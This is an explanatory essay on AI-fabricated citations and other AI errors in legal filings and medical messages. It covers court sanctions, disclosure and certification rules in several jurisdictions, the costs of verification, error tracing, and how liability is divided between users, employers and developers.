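England has no single equivalent, but the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) describes several duties that together serve a similar purpose. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court or put forward points they can't properly argue. A claim or defense also carries a statement of truth, in which the client or the lawyer confirms the facts. A skeleton argument, the written outline of a barrister's legal case, carries no such statement, so the judge relies on the lawyer's name and professional duties.

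In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court set out the penalties, which range from a public rebuke and an order to pay costs to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. In a case the court heard alongside it, a solicitor had in effect put his name to legal research that his client had done with AI. He had not checked it, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

### What an invented case reveals

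When a filing cites an invented case, it is hard to believe a lawyer who says she checked it. Spill's *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate* reproduces a ruling in which the judge noted that the candidate had not explained how her "manual" check of some legal memoranda missed the nonexistent cases. She also said she had used established research platforms, but the judge saw no evidence that any such platform contains fabricated citations.

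Most AI errors give a judge much less evidence of how the brief was prepared. A brief may describe a real case wrongly, leave out a decision that goes the other way, or make a weak argument when a stronger one was available. Human lawyers make the same mistakes, so these errors don't show that AI was involved or that nobody reviewed the draft. They also take longer to find, because somebody has to read the case and not just search for its name.

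A brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, had both kinds of error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants told the court the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. He had removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases, so the new version was just as misleading about the law and its errors were harder to spot.

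A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted filing without checking it also goes undetected if the AI happened to cite real cases accurately, because her filing looks the same as one that somebody verified line by line. Court records therefore show only some of the nominal reviews, all of them ones that went wrong.

### From one airline case to more than two thousand

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee. One lawyer researched the brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it because the first was not admitted to that federal court. The colleague read it for style but did not look up the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them and the judge asked for copies, the two men filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm \$5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*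 (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which is Rule 11's standard for legal arguments. Castel also made clear that the lawyers would have fared better if they had admitted the problem early.

Firms with more resources have made the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologized to a bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for invented citations and other AI errors that opposing lawyers had found in a filing. The firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its rules for verifying AI output and that a second review had missed the errors.

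Penalties have become much harsher for lawyers who repeat the offense. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented citations and eight fabricated quotations across three filings in five months. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the court sanctioned the lawyers and their client. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that in *Rivera*, an Alabama case, a federal court suspended a lawyer from practicing before it for three months, removed the lawyer's firm from the case, and ordered the lawyer and firm to pay more than \$47,000 of the other side's fees.

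In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), which the National Law Review describes, a New York judge ended the case by entering judgment against a lawyer's client after the lawyer kept filing false citations. The risk of such a ruling gives lawyers a strong reason to check their citations, but the client who loses may never have known that the lawyer used AI.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves. A Florida opinion, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), cites the database's count of 497 American cases involving lawyers by early August. Those cases alone make up 21% of the November total, so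 lawyers account for between a fifth and a half of the cases worldwide.

The smaller share, from lawyers, matters more for sign-off. Judges already treat arguments from people without lawyers with caution, as the Civil Justice Council notes, whereas they rely on a lawyer's professional duties. An invented case therefore does more harm when a lawyer's signature has led the judge to trust it.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves, a group that includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. It attributes 18 to lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed incidents and warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

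The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undeclared AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026). In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. In another, a junior solicitor quoted a statute that didn't exist. A lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service also cited an imaginary precedent. Many hearings never lead to a published judgment, so 25 is a minimum.

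### Why a falling count may not mean better checking

Charlotin's quarterly totals fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded 117 in the fourth quarter, a figure that will probably rise as courts publish more decisions and he finds them. He mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

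Lawyers don't seem to be using less AI. Brinsa describes Stanford research on 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of complaints filed by lawyers that showed AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026.

If models invent fewer cases, the number of briefs that reach court with an invented case can fall even while lawyers check less. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs, 10% of the drafts contain an invented case, and lawyers properly check 80% of all the drafts. About 200 of the 2,000 unchecked briefs would contain an invented case. Now suppose a better model invents a case in only 2% of drafts, and lawyers have come to trust it and check only half. About 100 briefs would then reach court with an invented case, but the number of unchecked briefs would have risen to 5,000.

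These numbers are made up, and lawyers may be checking more than ever after three years of publicity. We can't tell from Charlotin's totals which explanation is right. To find out, courts would have to sample ordinary filings, including those nobody has complained about, and check each citation against the case it names.

### The corrected draft that stayed on the computer

The Florida case *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026) shows how a filing can go wrong even if a lawyer checks the citations. Barry Leff, representing JMOR, asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review an order that canceled a clerk's default, which is a finding against a party who has not responded to a lawsuit in time. The petition claimed that the court had "repeatedly entertained, and granted" such requests, but it cited a nonexistent decision from that court and real cases that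 didn't support the claim.

The judges dismissed the petition on June 30 and told Leff to explain himself. He replied that he usually had AI research and draft a document, then verified every citation and revised the text. He said he had done so here and had removed all the false authorities, but had opened the wrong version while making his final edits and filed the AI's original draft. He sent the court the petition he said he had meant to file.

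On this account, the failure came between the check and the filing, because nothing tied Leff's approval to a particular file. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, reads the case this way and recommends attaching every approval to a specific version, so that nobody can swap it for another unnoticed. That would have prevented this mistake. Rereading the petition before filing it would have too, because Leff was editing the wrong file and the invented authorities he remembered deleting were still in it.

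The judges then read the petition that Leff said he had intended to file, and found that it left out the controlling law. Florida courts had held in numerous decisions since at least 1979 that they could not hear this kind of request. Any competent research, "using AI or otherwise", should have found those decisions. Leff could not have found them by his method, because he checked only the citations the AI had included. He also needed to check for himself whether the court had the power to hear the case.

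The version mix-up explains why the invented cases reached the court, but a search for contrary law had also either failed or never happened. If Leff had filed the right draft, the judges would still have dismissed it, but without the invented cases to reveal how he worked, they might have taken it for an ordinary bad petition. Instead, they referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, holding that filing the wrong draft did not excuse the false citations.

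The judges did not decide whether Leff's story was true. Other lawyers have told similar stories with less evidence. In a decision from the New York courts, a lawyer blamed malware for the difference between the document he had prepared and the one he had filed, but did not give the judge the original. Brinsa reports that a federal prosecutor also blamed a draft filed by mistake and did not mention that AI had produced the errors. The Justice Department's own investigators found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated his duty of candor. Leff at least produced the other draft, although a lawyer could write such a draft after the court complains. A dated copy from before the filing would be much better evidence.

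### Declaring AI use or certifying the authorities

Courts have tried to prevent such filings by requiring people to declare that they used AI, or by requiring everyone to certify that the authorities they cite are genuine. Canada has a clear example of each.

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required any document prepared for a case to include a declaration if it contains AI-generated content. People who only asked AI to suggest changes to their own writing don't have to declare it. The court promises that a declaration will not, in itself, count against anyone. Even so, its chief justice reported only three or four declarations among almost 28,000 filings in 2024.

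Some of those filings were surely routine forms, and nobody knows how many contained AI text. But if only 1% did, the court should have received 280 declarations, and about one in 70 of the people who should have declared AI use did so. The court has since penalized people it caught. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), it ordered a lawyer who had used an AI research tool without declaring it to pay \$100 in costs personally, and in *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), it removed a self-represented man's filing from the record. Both had attracted attention by citing cases that didn't exist.

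The promise of no adverse inference binds the judge, but it removes only part of the penalty for disclosure. The opposing lawyer may still check a declared filing more carefully, and the client may ask about the bill. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when it was compulsory. But a lawyer who stays silent runs almost no risk of exposure if the brief contains no invented cases.

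Ontario took the other approach in December 2024. Whoever signs a factum, the written argument in a civil case, must certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. A case from an official court website or an established legal publisher counts as authentic unless there is evidence against it. The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so signing doesn't reveal AI use or carry a disclosure penalty. It also works when nobody can establish where a false citation came from, as in *State v. Smith*.

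The certification hasn't stopped invented cases altogether. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), decided five months after the rule took effect, an Ontario judge could not find several of the cases cited in a lawyer's factum. Ontario's rule also doesn't produce a figure to compare with the Federal Court's. If everyone signs the same sentence, counting signatures doesn't show how many people looked up the cases.

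Florida adopted a stricter version in 2026. Several of its local courts had begun requiring AI declarations, with differing rules. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced these with one statewide rule and barred local courts from requiring AI disclosure. Since June 15, everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, has represented that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

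Florida's wording leaves less room for excuses than Ontario's. An Ontario signer certifies being satisfied, which describes the signer's own state of mind. Florida's promise about authorities concerns whether the cases exist, and it lacks the qualifier "to the best of the signer's knowledge", which the rule attaches to the promise that there are good grounds for the filing. In *JMOR*, the judges applied the clause on authorities to a lawyer who may sincerely have believed that he had removed every false citation.

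The three rules treat the same filing differently:

| What was filed | Breaks the Federal Court's rule? | Breaks Ontario's rule? | Breaks Florida's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text with genuine, checked authorities and no declaration | Yes | No | No |
| AI text with an invented case, properly declared | Not the declaration rule | Yes, if nobody checked | Yes |
| Human text with an invented case copied from a website | Not the declaration rule | Yes, if nobody checked | Yes |
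| A real case, wrongly described | Not the declaration rule | Probably not | Probably |

The Federal Court's declaration can prompt a judge to look closely at a filing before anything has gone wrong, which neither certification does. But it only flags filings by people honest enough to make it, and they may be the ones most likely to have checked. None of the rules would catch the problem in Leff's corrected draft, which left out a line of cases. Florida's judges had to rely on the ordinary duty of competence for that.

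Some American judges require both disclosure and certification. The Civil Justice Council quotes an order by a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania that requires people to disclose their use of generative AI, identify the tool and the passages it generated, and certify every citation. This gives the judge more information than either requirement alone, but it also creates more paperwork, and disclosure still depends on people being honest.

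### Where England wants a declaration

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, decided against requiring lawyers to declare AI use. Its interim report gave practical reasons. Lawyers will soon have trouble saying when they have used AI, because it is built into so much of their software. A declaration could also delay the case by prompting arguments about how a lawyer had used AI. Naming the tool might even suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

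Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the final version, published in October 2026, kept this view. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in claims, defenses or skeleton arguments, or name their tools, but their existing duties would still make them responsible for accuracy.

The council wants witnesses, by contrast, to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), this is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. Experts could use AI but would have to explain how they used it in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

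This is a sensible place to draw the line. A judge can check a lawyer's citation without knowing who typed it, but a witness statement is valuable because it comes from someone who was there, and checking the text afterwards can't restore that. In one case that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a personal statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Even if every fact in the result had been right, it would have described the mother's grief as the officer and the software imagined it.

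The proposals do little about people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases. No professional body can discipline them, and AI may be the only legal help they can afford. The council recommended urgent work on guidance for them but had not yet proposed a rule.

### Who has to supervise the check

In many firms, one person signs a filing and another checks it. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and did not verify the results. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two colleagues signed the documents without reading them. The local lawyer read them but didn't check the citations, even though he had found a faulty one in an earlier brief. Superiors had told a fourth colleague to make limited edits and not to do a "substantive review", which the judge called an "untenable position".

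More names on a filing do not mean more checking. In the Overstock suit, four people besides the AI user could have caught the errors, and each had some reason to leave it to the others. Judge Julie Robinson held that lawyers had broken the federal rule by signing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026). She also found that the colleague who had been told to hold back would have discovered the errors with a reasonable inquiry.

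Guidance on supervision has begun to separate these roles. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on October 31, has different guidelines for firm managers, lawyers who directly supervise others, juniors, and those who oversee outside vendors and automated systems. Another guideline covers agentic AI, meaning software that has authority to act as well as draft. The association can't discipline anyone, but New York's courts can, and they may consult the guidelines when deciding what a careful firm would have done.

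The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, addressed supervision in June 2026. It has also applied similar principles to Garfield Law, a firm built around using AI to prepare small debt claims, which it authorized on condition that named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Garfield's system doesn't propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented authorities too high. This protects clients and courts from the most notorious error, but it also means that if the solicitors stopped reading the documents, there would be no invented cases to reveal it.

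Courts also have to decide how much a firm's safeguards should count in its favor. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske* led his firm's AI subcommittee. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Brinsa reports that the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. The judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility, and ordered the signer to pay \$2,500 himself.

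A firm that trained its staff seems to deserve more leniency than one that ignored the problem. But a written policy and a training record are easy to produce, and they didn't make anyone open the cases. If they are enough to excuse a firm, the firm has less reason to check whether its partners follow the policy. Before excusing a firm, a judge could ask it for the results of spot checks on earlier filings.

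### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI will often have negligible net value for lawyers because they must check its work. He says that AI output has no dependable connection to reality, that lawyers can't see how a model reached it, and that their duties to the court require them to verify it by hand. The more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify.

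Hopkins gives an example from outside the law. If a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced employee spends fifteen minutes verifying the result, the organization loses five minutes. It also moves the work from whoever used to write the draft to someone whose time probably costs more.

The best reply is that a good lawyer would have done much of this checking anyway. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Without AI, the lawyer spends four hours finding the cases, four reading them and two writing, or ten hours in all. With AI, she spends half an hour on instructions and gets a draft that appears to save nine and a half hours. She still needs four hours to read the cases, and another hour and a half to search for decisions that the AI left out. The total is six hours, so checking uses up more than half of the apparent saving, but she still saves four hours.

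The saving is smaller if the draft is bad. If five of the 20 cases are invented or irrelevant, the lawyer would need two more hours to find and read replacements at the same pace, and would have to rewrite the passages that relied on them. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for unreliable tools and for documents where every sentence needs a source. It is weaker for tasks such as putting documents in date order or shortening the lawyer's own draft, where she already knows what the result should contain.

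The reply also assumes that the lawyer reads cases AI found as critically as cases she found herself. The radiologists and doctors who accepted wrong suggestions from AI are a reason to doubt this. And the lawyer who skips the reading gains the most from AI, because she saves nine and a half hours instead of four.

Software can do part of the checking. Hicks describes free tools, built by the nonprofit Free Law Project, that check AI's legal work against real court records. Looking up 20 citations this way costs almost nothing, so lawyers have little excuse for filing an invented case. But a lawyer could run such a tool, delete the citations it failed to find, and sign the rest unread. The judge would then find every cited case in the database, and nothing in the brief would show whether the lawyer had opened any of them.

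## Tracing an error and dividing liability

When a signed document causes harm, someone has to find out how the error got into it, but the signature identifies only the signer. Suppose the patient who received the message about her hepatitis B vaccine believes it, skips the injection and later catches the virus. An investigator would need to know whether AI wrote the message, which system and version, what it produced, what the doctor changed, and who could have caught the mistake. If nobody kept a record of the AI's use, the investigator may stop at the first question and conclude that a doctor made a mistake.

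### Was it AI?

The Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith* on December 4, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a lawyer's brief in the criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had not checked the brief well enough. She could not explain how the cases got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding about where the citations came from.

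The court didn't need to establish where the false citation came from, because lawyers must verify their citations whatever the source. Preventing another one does require knowing the source, since a chatbot, an AI summary in a search engine and a colleague's bad notes would each call for a different remedy. The lawyer's denial doesn't settle the question even if it is true, because it covers the writing of the passage and not the research behind it.

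Denials can also be false. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that in February 2026 a justice of the same court asked Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, whether he had used AI for a brief with dozens of flawed citations. Lake said no, but admitted days later that he had. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck his brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred him for discipline. The court still called the brief only "potentially AI-generated," according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026).

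Nebraska's federal trial court requires lawyers to account for AI use before anyone has found an error. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rules, every brief there must include a certification that either nobody used generative AI to draft it or a human signer verified all the generated text. If an error is found, an investigator can compare the certification with what the lawyer says later. The certification can still be false, and the rule doesn't apply in state courts, where *Smith* was heard.

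In the vaccine case, the hospital's messaging software might have a record of offering the doctor a draft. But if she had pasted the patient's question into a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital would have no record of it. An AI detector would be little help with a message of a few sentences.

### Which system, and what did it produce?

To find the cause, an investigator needs to know which version of the AI wrote the message, look up that version's known errors and test whether it repeats this one. A vendor can replace the model behind a button without changing the button, so the draft a doctor gets in March may come from a different system than the one she gets in September. The investigator also needs a saved copy of the draft the doctor saw, because language models choose their words partly at random and entering the same request again may not reproduce it.

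Public records often don't identify the AI system behind an error. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, files some incidents under an "unnamed large language model developer." Another entry, under *AI research tool developers*, concerns a report on AI that the accounting firm KPMG published in October 2025. The AI-detection company GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The pattern suggested that KPMG had used an AI research tool and nobody had checked its output, but the system and the extent of its involvement remain unconfirmed. If a tool did invent citation details, its maker has no error report to act on.

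An investigation can find out much more when the prompts and outputs survive. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* describes a lawsuit over the US government's decision to end more than 1,400 grants because they related to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Government staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They wanted a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters.

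These records let the judge reconstruct the decisions. The staff had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT had linked a study on whaling to DEI. The staff had not examined the grant applications, and the judge found no example of a person who read ChatGPT's reasoning, disagreed and decided otherwise.

The government did not hand over some of the ChatGPT material at first. After it did, the judge concluded that it had not searched for evidence in good faith and that the court had received misrepresentations. Without those records, the plaintiffs would have been arguing about decisions that officials appeared to have made themselves.

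### What the person changed, and who could have stopped it

If the AI's draft told the patient that her vaccination status was unclear, and the doctor changed this to say, wrongly, that she had received the vaccine, the mistake would be the doctor's. If the draft already contained the false statement and the doctor left it in, the software made the mistake and the doctor failed to catch it. The patient receives the same message in both cases, so an investigator can tell them apart only by comparing the message with the draft. Hiding the draft could protect a vendor from blame for its software's mistake, or leave it under suspicion for a mistake the doctor made.

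*Radiologist burnout*, published in January 2026, reports that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. An investigator can then see whether the AI flagged something that the radiologist dismissed.

The last question, who could have caught the error, applies to the hospital and the software vendor as well as the doctor. The hospital may have connected the drafting software to her inbox without giving it the vaccination records. A manager may have expected forty replies an hour. The vendor may have received complaints about the same mistake. An investigator would want the doctor's workload that day, any earlier complaints, and the share of planted test errors the hospital's doctors caught, if it had ever run such a test. Concealing the AI makes the workload figures misleading, because forty replies in an hour will look like the work of a fast doctor rather than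 a sign that nobody was checking drafts.

### One mistake, a hundred signatures

Some errors look trivial one at a time. Suppose a drafting model occasionally gives the adult dose of a painkiller in a message about a child. A hundred doctors each sign 1,000 of the model's messages about children a year, and one in every 1,000 goes out with the error. Together they send about 100 wrong doses a year, about one each. Each clinic records that a doctor gave the wrong dose and perhaps reminds the doctor to be careful.

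Suppose also that doctors who write their own messages make this mistake once in 10,000. A doctor who signs 1,000 messages without using AI still has about a 10% chance of making it at least once in a year, so a single error doesn't make anyone stand out. The pattern appears only when somebody combines the reports and knows which messages the model drafted. With 900 other doctors in the region who don't use AI, the year's figures would be:

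| | Messages | Wrong doses | Per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by the model | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Written without AI | 900,000 | 90 | 10 |
| All messages, AI use not recorded | 1,000,000 | 190 | 19 |

A regulator who could see the first two rows would find ten times the usual error rate and call the vendor. If she could see only the last row, she might notice that errors had almost doubled, but she could just as easily blame tired doctors. The clinics would then keep reminding doctors one by one, even though the vendor might be able to correct the model for all the clinics at once.

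Missing reports can also protect the vendor in court. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that once a failure appears often enough in a shared database, developers should have a duty to guard against it. If a hundred clinics filed the wrong doses as human error, the vendor can more plausibly claim it could not have foreseen them.

Statistics can also overcount AI errors. Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI failures, included *State v. Smith* among 48 incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved, though the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America points out that the tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish where false citations came from. Newsroom America could not determine whether software or a person had made the mistake.

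One doubtful entry in 48 matters because the errors don't cancel out. People now suspect AI as soon as they see an invented legal case, but a wrong dose looks like an ordinary slip. A tracker built from reports of suspected AI errors will therefore include too many mistakes that people associate with AI and too few that they associate with doctors.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests how well language models classify incidents compared with human experts. The tracker's reports come from the AI Incident Database, and MIT acknowledges that voluntary reporting gives it some sampling bias. A doctor who doesn't know that the vendor's model caused her mistake has no reason to report it there, and better classification cannot make up for reports that nobody filed.

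### Whom the patient can sue

The patient with hepatitis B could sue the doctor for negligence, but would have to show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the illness. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the law has traditionally held clinicians liable, although decisions made with AI also involve hospitals, developers and manufacturers. Radiologists were split in a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, with 41% expecting the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI and another 41% preferring to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

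The patient could usually sue the hospital as well if it employs the doctor. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of employees doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as setting an impossible pace. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for paying the full damages. But employers generally aren't vicariously liable for independent contractors, and many doctors work in hospitals that don't employ them.

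An organization can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software either. In the grants case, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge replied that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", which was its "chosen instrument". The ruling concerned constitutional rights rather than compensation for an injury, so it doesn't decide how a malpractice case would end. But a hospital that chose a drafting tool and then blamed it would face the same objection.

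The third possible defendant is the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability for products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The maker cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a doctor, should have caught the error.

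The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. If an AI system's complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume whichever the victim shows is likely. A victim with a plausible claim can also ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, but she can't ask for an AI system's logs unless she knows that one was used. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, even if she hasn't found out by then.

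These rules cover death, injury and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because a chatbot invented a case could not use them to sue the chatbot's maker. A version of a model that reached the market before December 9 may fall under the older directive, which does not expressly cover software.

The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, including the fault of those who use AI. No U.S. jurisdiction has adopted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems, but only in discrimination cases.

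### How the liability rule changes checking

Lawsuits compensate victims, and the prospect of one also affects how carefully people work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, uses a mathematical model to compare holding an AI's user liable with holding its developer liable.

In an example of the model, an engineer chooses between a standard bridge design and a cheaper new one. The standard design is safe and earns him nothing extra. The new one earns him *V*, but with probability *q* it is dangerous and will cost other people *H*, which is more than *V*. If that happens, he also loses *d* in reputation, whoever pays the compensation.

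An AI tells the engineer whether the new design is safe. With probability *p*, the AI's information is sound and its answer is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its answer is right only half the time. The engineer can spend *k* on a check that exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm. The developer can pay to increase *p*, but the engineer can't see whether it has done so.

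If the AI approves the new design, the engineer can build it unchecked, check first and build it only if he finds no hallucination, or keep to the standard design. When he is liable for *H*, he keeps to the standard design if the AI is very unreliable, checks if it is moderately reliable, and builds the new design unchecked if it is very reliable. In De Chiara and colleagues' example, where *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, he checks when *p* is between about 14% and 89%.

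Take *p* = 50%. Of the new designs that the AI approves, 12.5% are dangerous. If the engineer skips the check and is liable, he can expect to gain 4 − 12.5% × (20 + 4) = 1. If the developer is liable, he risks only his reputation and can expect 4 − 12.5% × 4 = 3.5. Checking reduces the chance of harm after an approval from 12.5% to 2.5%, but it also makes him give up some designs that would have been safe. His expected gains, before paying for the AI, are:

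| Who pays for the harm | If he skips the check | If he checks and acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| The developer | 3.50 | 2.37 |

He therefore checks only when he is liable. With these values, the possible damage to his reputation is too small to make him check under developer liability, however unreliable the AI is. A larger *d* could keep him checking.

But if only the engineer is liable, the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because the engineer can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can be the better rule only when it gets users to check. Once the AI is reliable enough to make checking unnecessary, developer liability is better. If users could see how accurate the AI was, user liability would give both sides the right incentives.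 Incident reports that name the model are one way to learn its accuracy, so hiding AI errors also weakens the case for putting all the liability on users.

A good reviewer can make the developer less careful. When the developer is liable, making the AI more accurate saves it money on compensation, but if users' checks catch 80% of hallucinations, that saving is 80% smaller.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the engineer is liable if he didn't check and the developer is liable if he did. If a court can verify what he found, the engineer in this example would check whenever *p* was below about 93%, even when the AI was so poor that he would have kept to the standard design under ordinary user liability. The rule therefore encourages some wasteful checking and some reckless building. It also requires proof that he checked, and sometimes proof of what he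 found, which a signature alone doesn't provide.

The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Its most important simplification for hospitals is that one person keeps the profit, decides whether to check, and pays if liable. In practice, a hospital can collect the savings from fast replies and set how much time the doctor has to review them, while the doctor signs them.

### Where mock jurors put the blame

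A jury may not divide fault as an economist would recommend. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in invented cases about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Each participant judged two of the four cases. They first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

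Of the participants who passed an attention check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case, for a total of 97 verdicts. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave all of it to the company in only a minority of verdicts. In 71 of the 97 (73%), they moved some of it to the victim, the user or both.

Whether the victim and user were treated unfairly depends on the comparison. Three participants began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript and revised it differently:

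| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first revision gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions, which is how American courts often handle the share of a defendant who can't pay. The third cut the company's share and blamed the victim and user much more. Measured against the second revision, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) shifted extra blame to the victim or user. The 73% figure assumes that the company should be liable for everything its AI does, as an employer would be for an employee.

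Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent companies and users jointly liable for harm from generative AI, so that a victim could collect from the company even if jurors mostly blamed the user. They also tested whether jurors would manipulate the percentages of fault once they knew how these affected payment. Few did, with only 10 of 258 verdicts crossing a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But joint liability wouldn't help where the extra blame went to the victim.

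These jurors decided alone, without lawyers or deliberation, and all of them knew that AI was involved. A jury that never hears about the AI has no reason to consider the company that deployed it. If the jurors in the manuscript case hadn't known about the AI, the 55% of the fault that the first verdict assigned to the company and the AI together would have had to fall on the user and the victim.

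Other experiments have tested how jurors judge a professional who is responsible for the work. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes mock jurors judging a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 jurors considered a case about a brain bleed and 682 considered one about cancer. The radiologist's defense suffered if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When both had missed the bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

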